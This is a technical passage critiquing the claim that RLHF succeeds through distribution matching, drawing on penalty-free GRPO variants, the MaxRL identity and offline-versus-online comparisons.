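Korbak and colleagues claim that RLHF succeeds by matching a distribution. They base this on what they call a double dissociation, in which text degenerates under reward alone, while minimising a divergence works without reinforcement learning. They cite degeneration in translation, summarisation, story generation and similar tasks, and give the forward-KL method of Khalifa and colleagues as an example of success without reinforcement learning.

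DAPO and Dr. GRPO train reasoning models without a divergence penalty and still make them much more accurate, so maximising reward alone need not ruin a model when answers can be checked reliably. Models trained this way can still degenerate by other measures. In the Lean experiment, GRPO without a penalty lost coverage, while GRPO with a strong penalty kept most of it. Huang and colleagues' run without a penalty failed on the hardest problems. The penalty seems to matter more for preserving the range of answers a model can give than for getting one answer right.

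The MaxRL identity shows that training without a penalty can be written as distribution matching. Expected reward is the first-order approximation of ln c, and maximising ln c minimises a forward KL. But the target is the policy's own correct replies, which shift with every update. Korbak and colleagues' explanation of why RLHF preserves fluency and variety relies on a fixed target that contains the original model, and the MaxRL identity does not provide such a target.

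The second half of the argument shows only that developers can do without reinforcement learning as an algorithm, not that they can do without the reward. The forward-KL method still uses the reward, or a filter in its place, to build the target. Without either, the target would be the reference model and training would change nothing.

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training with the same penalty, so the penalty cannot explain why online training did better. They favor the explanation that the learned judge is simpler than the policy. Neither side of Korbak and colleagues' comparison isolates this factor.
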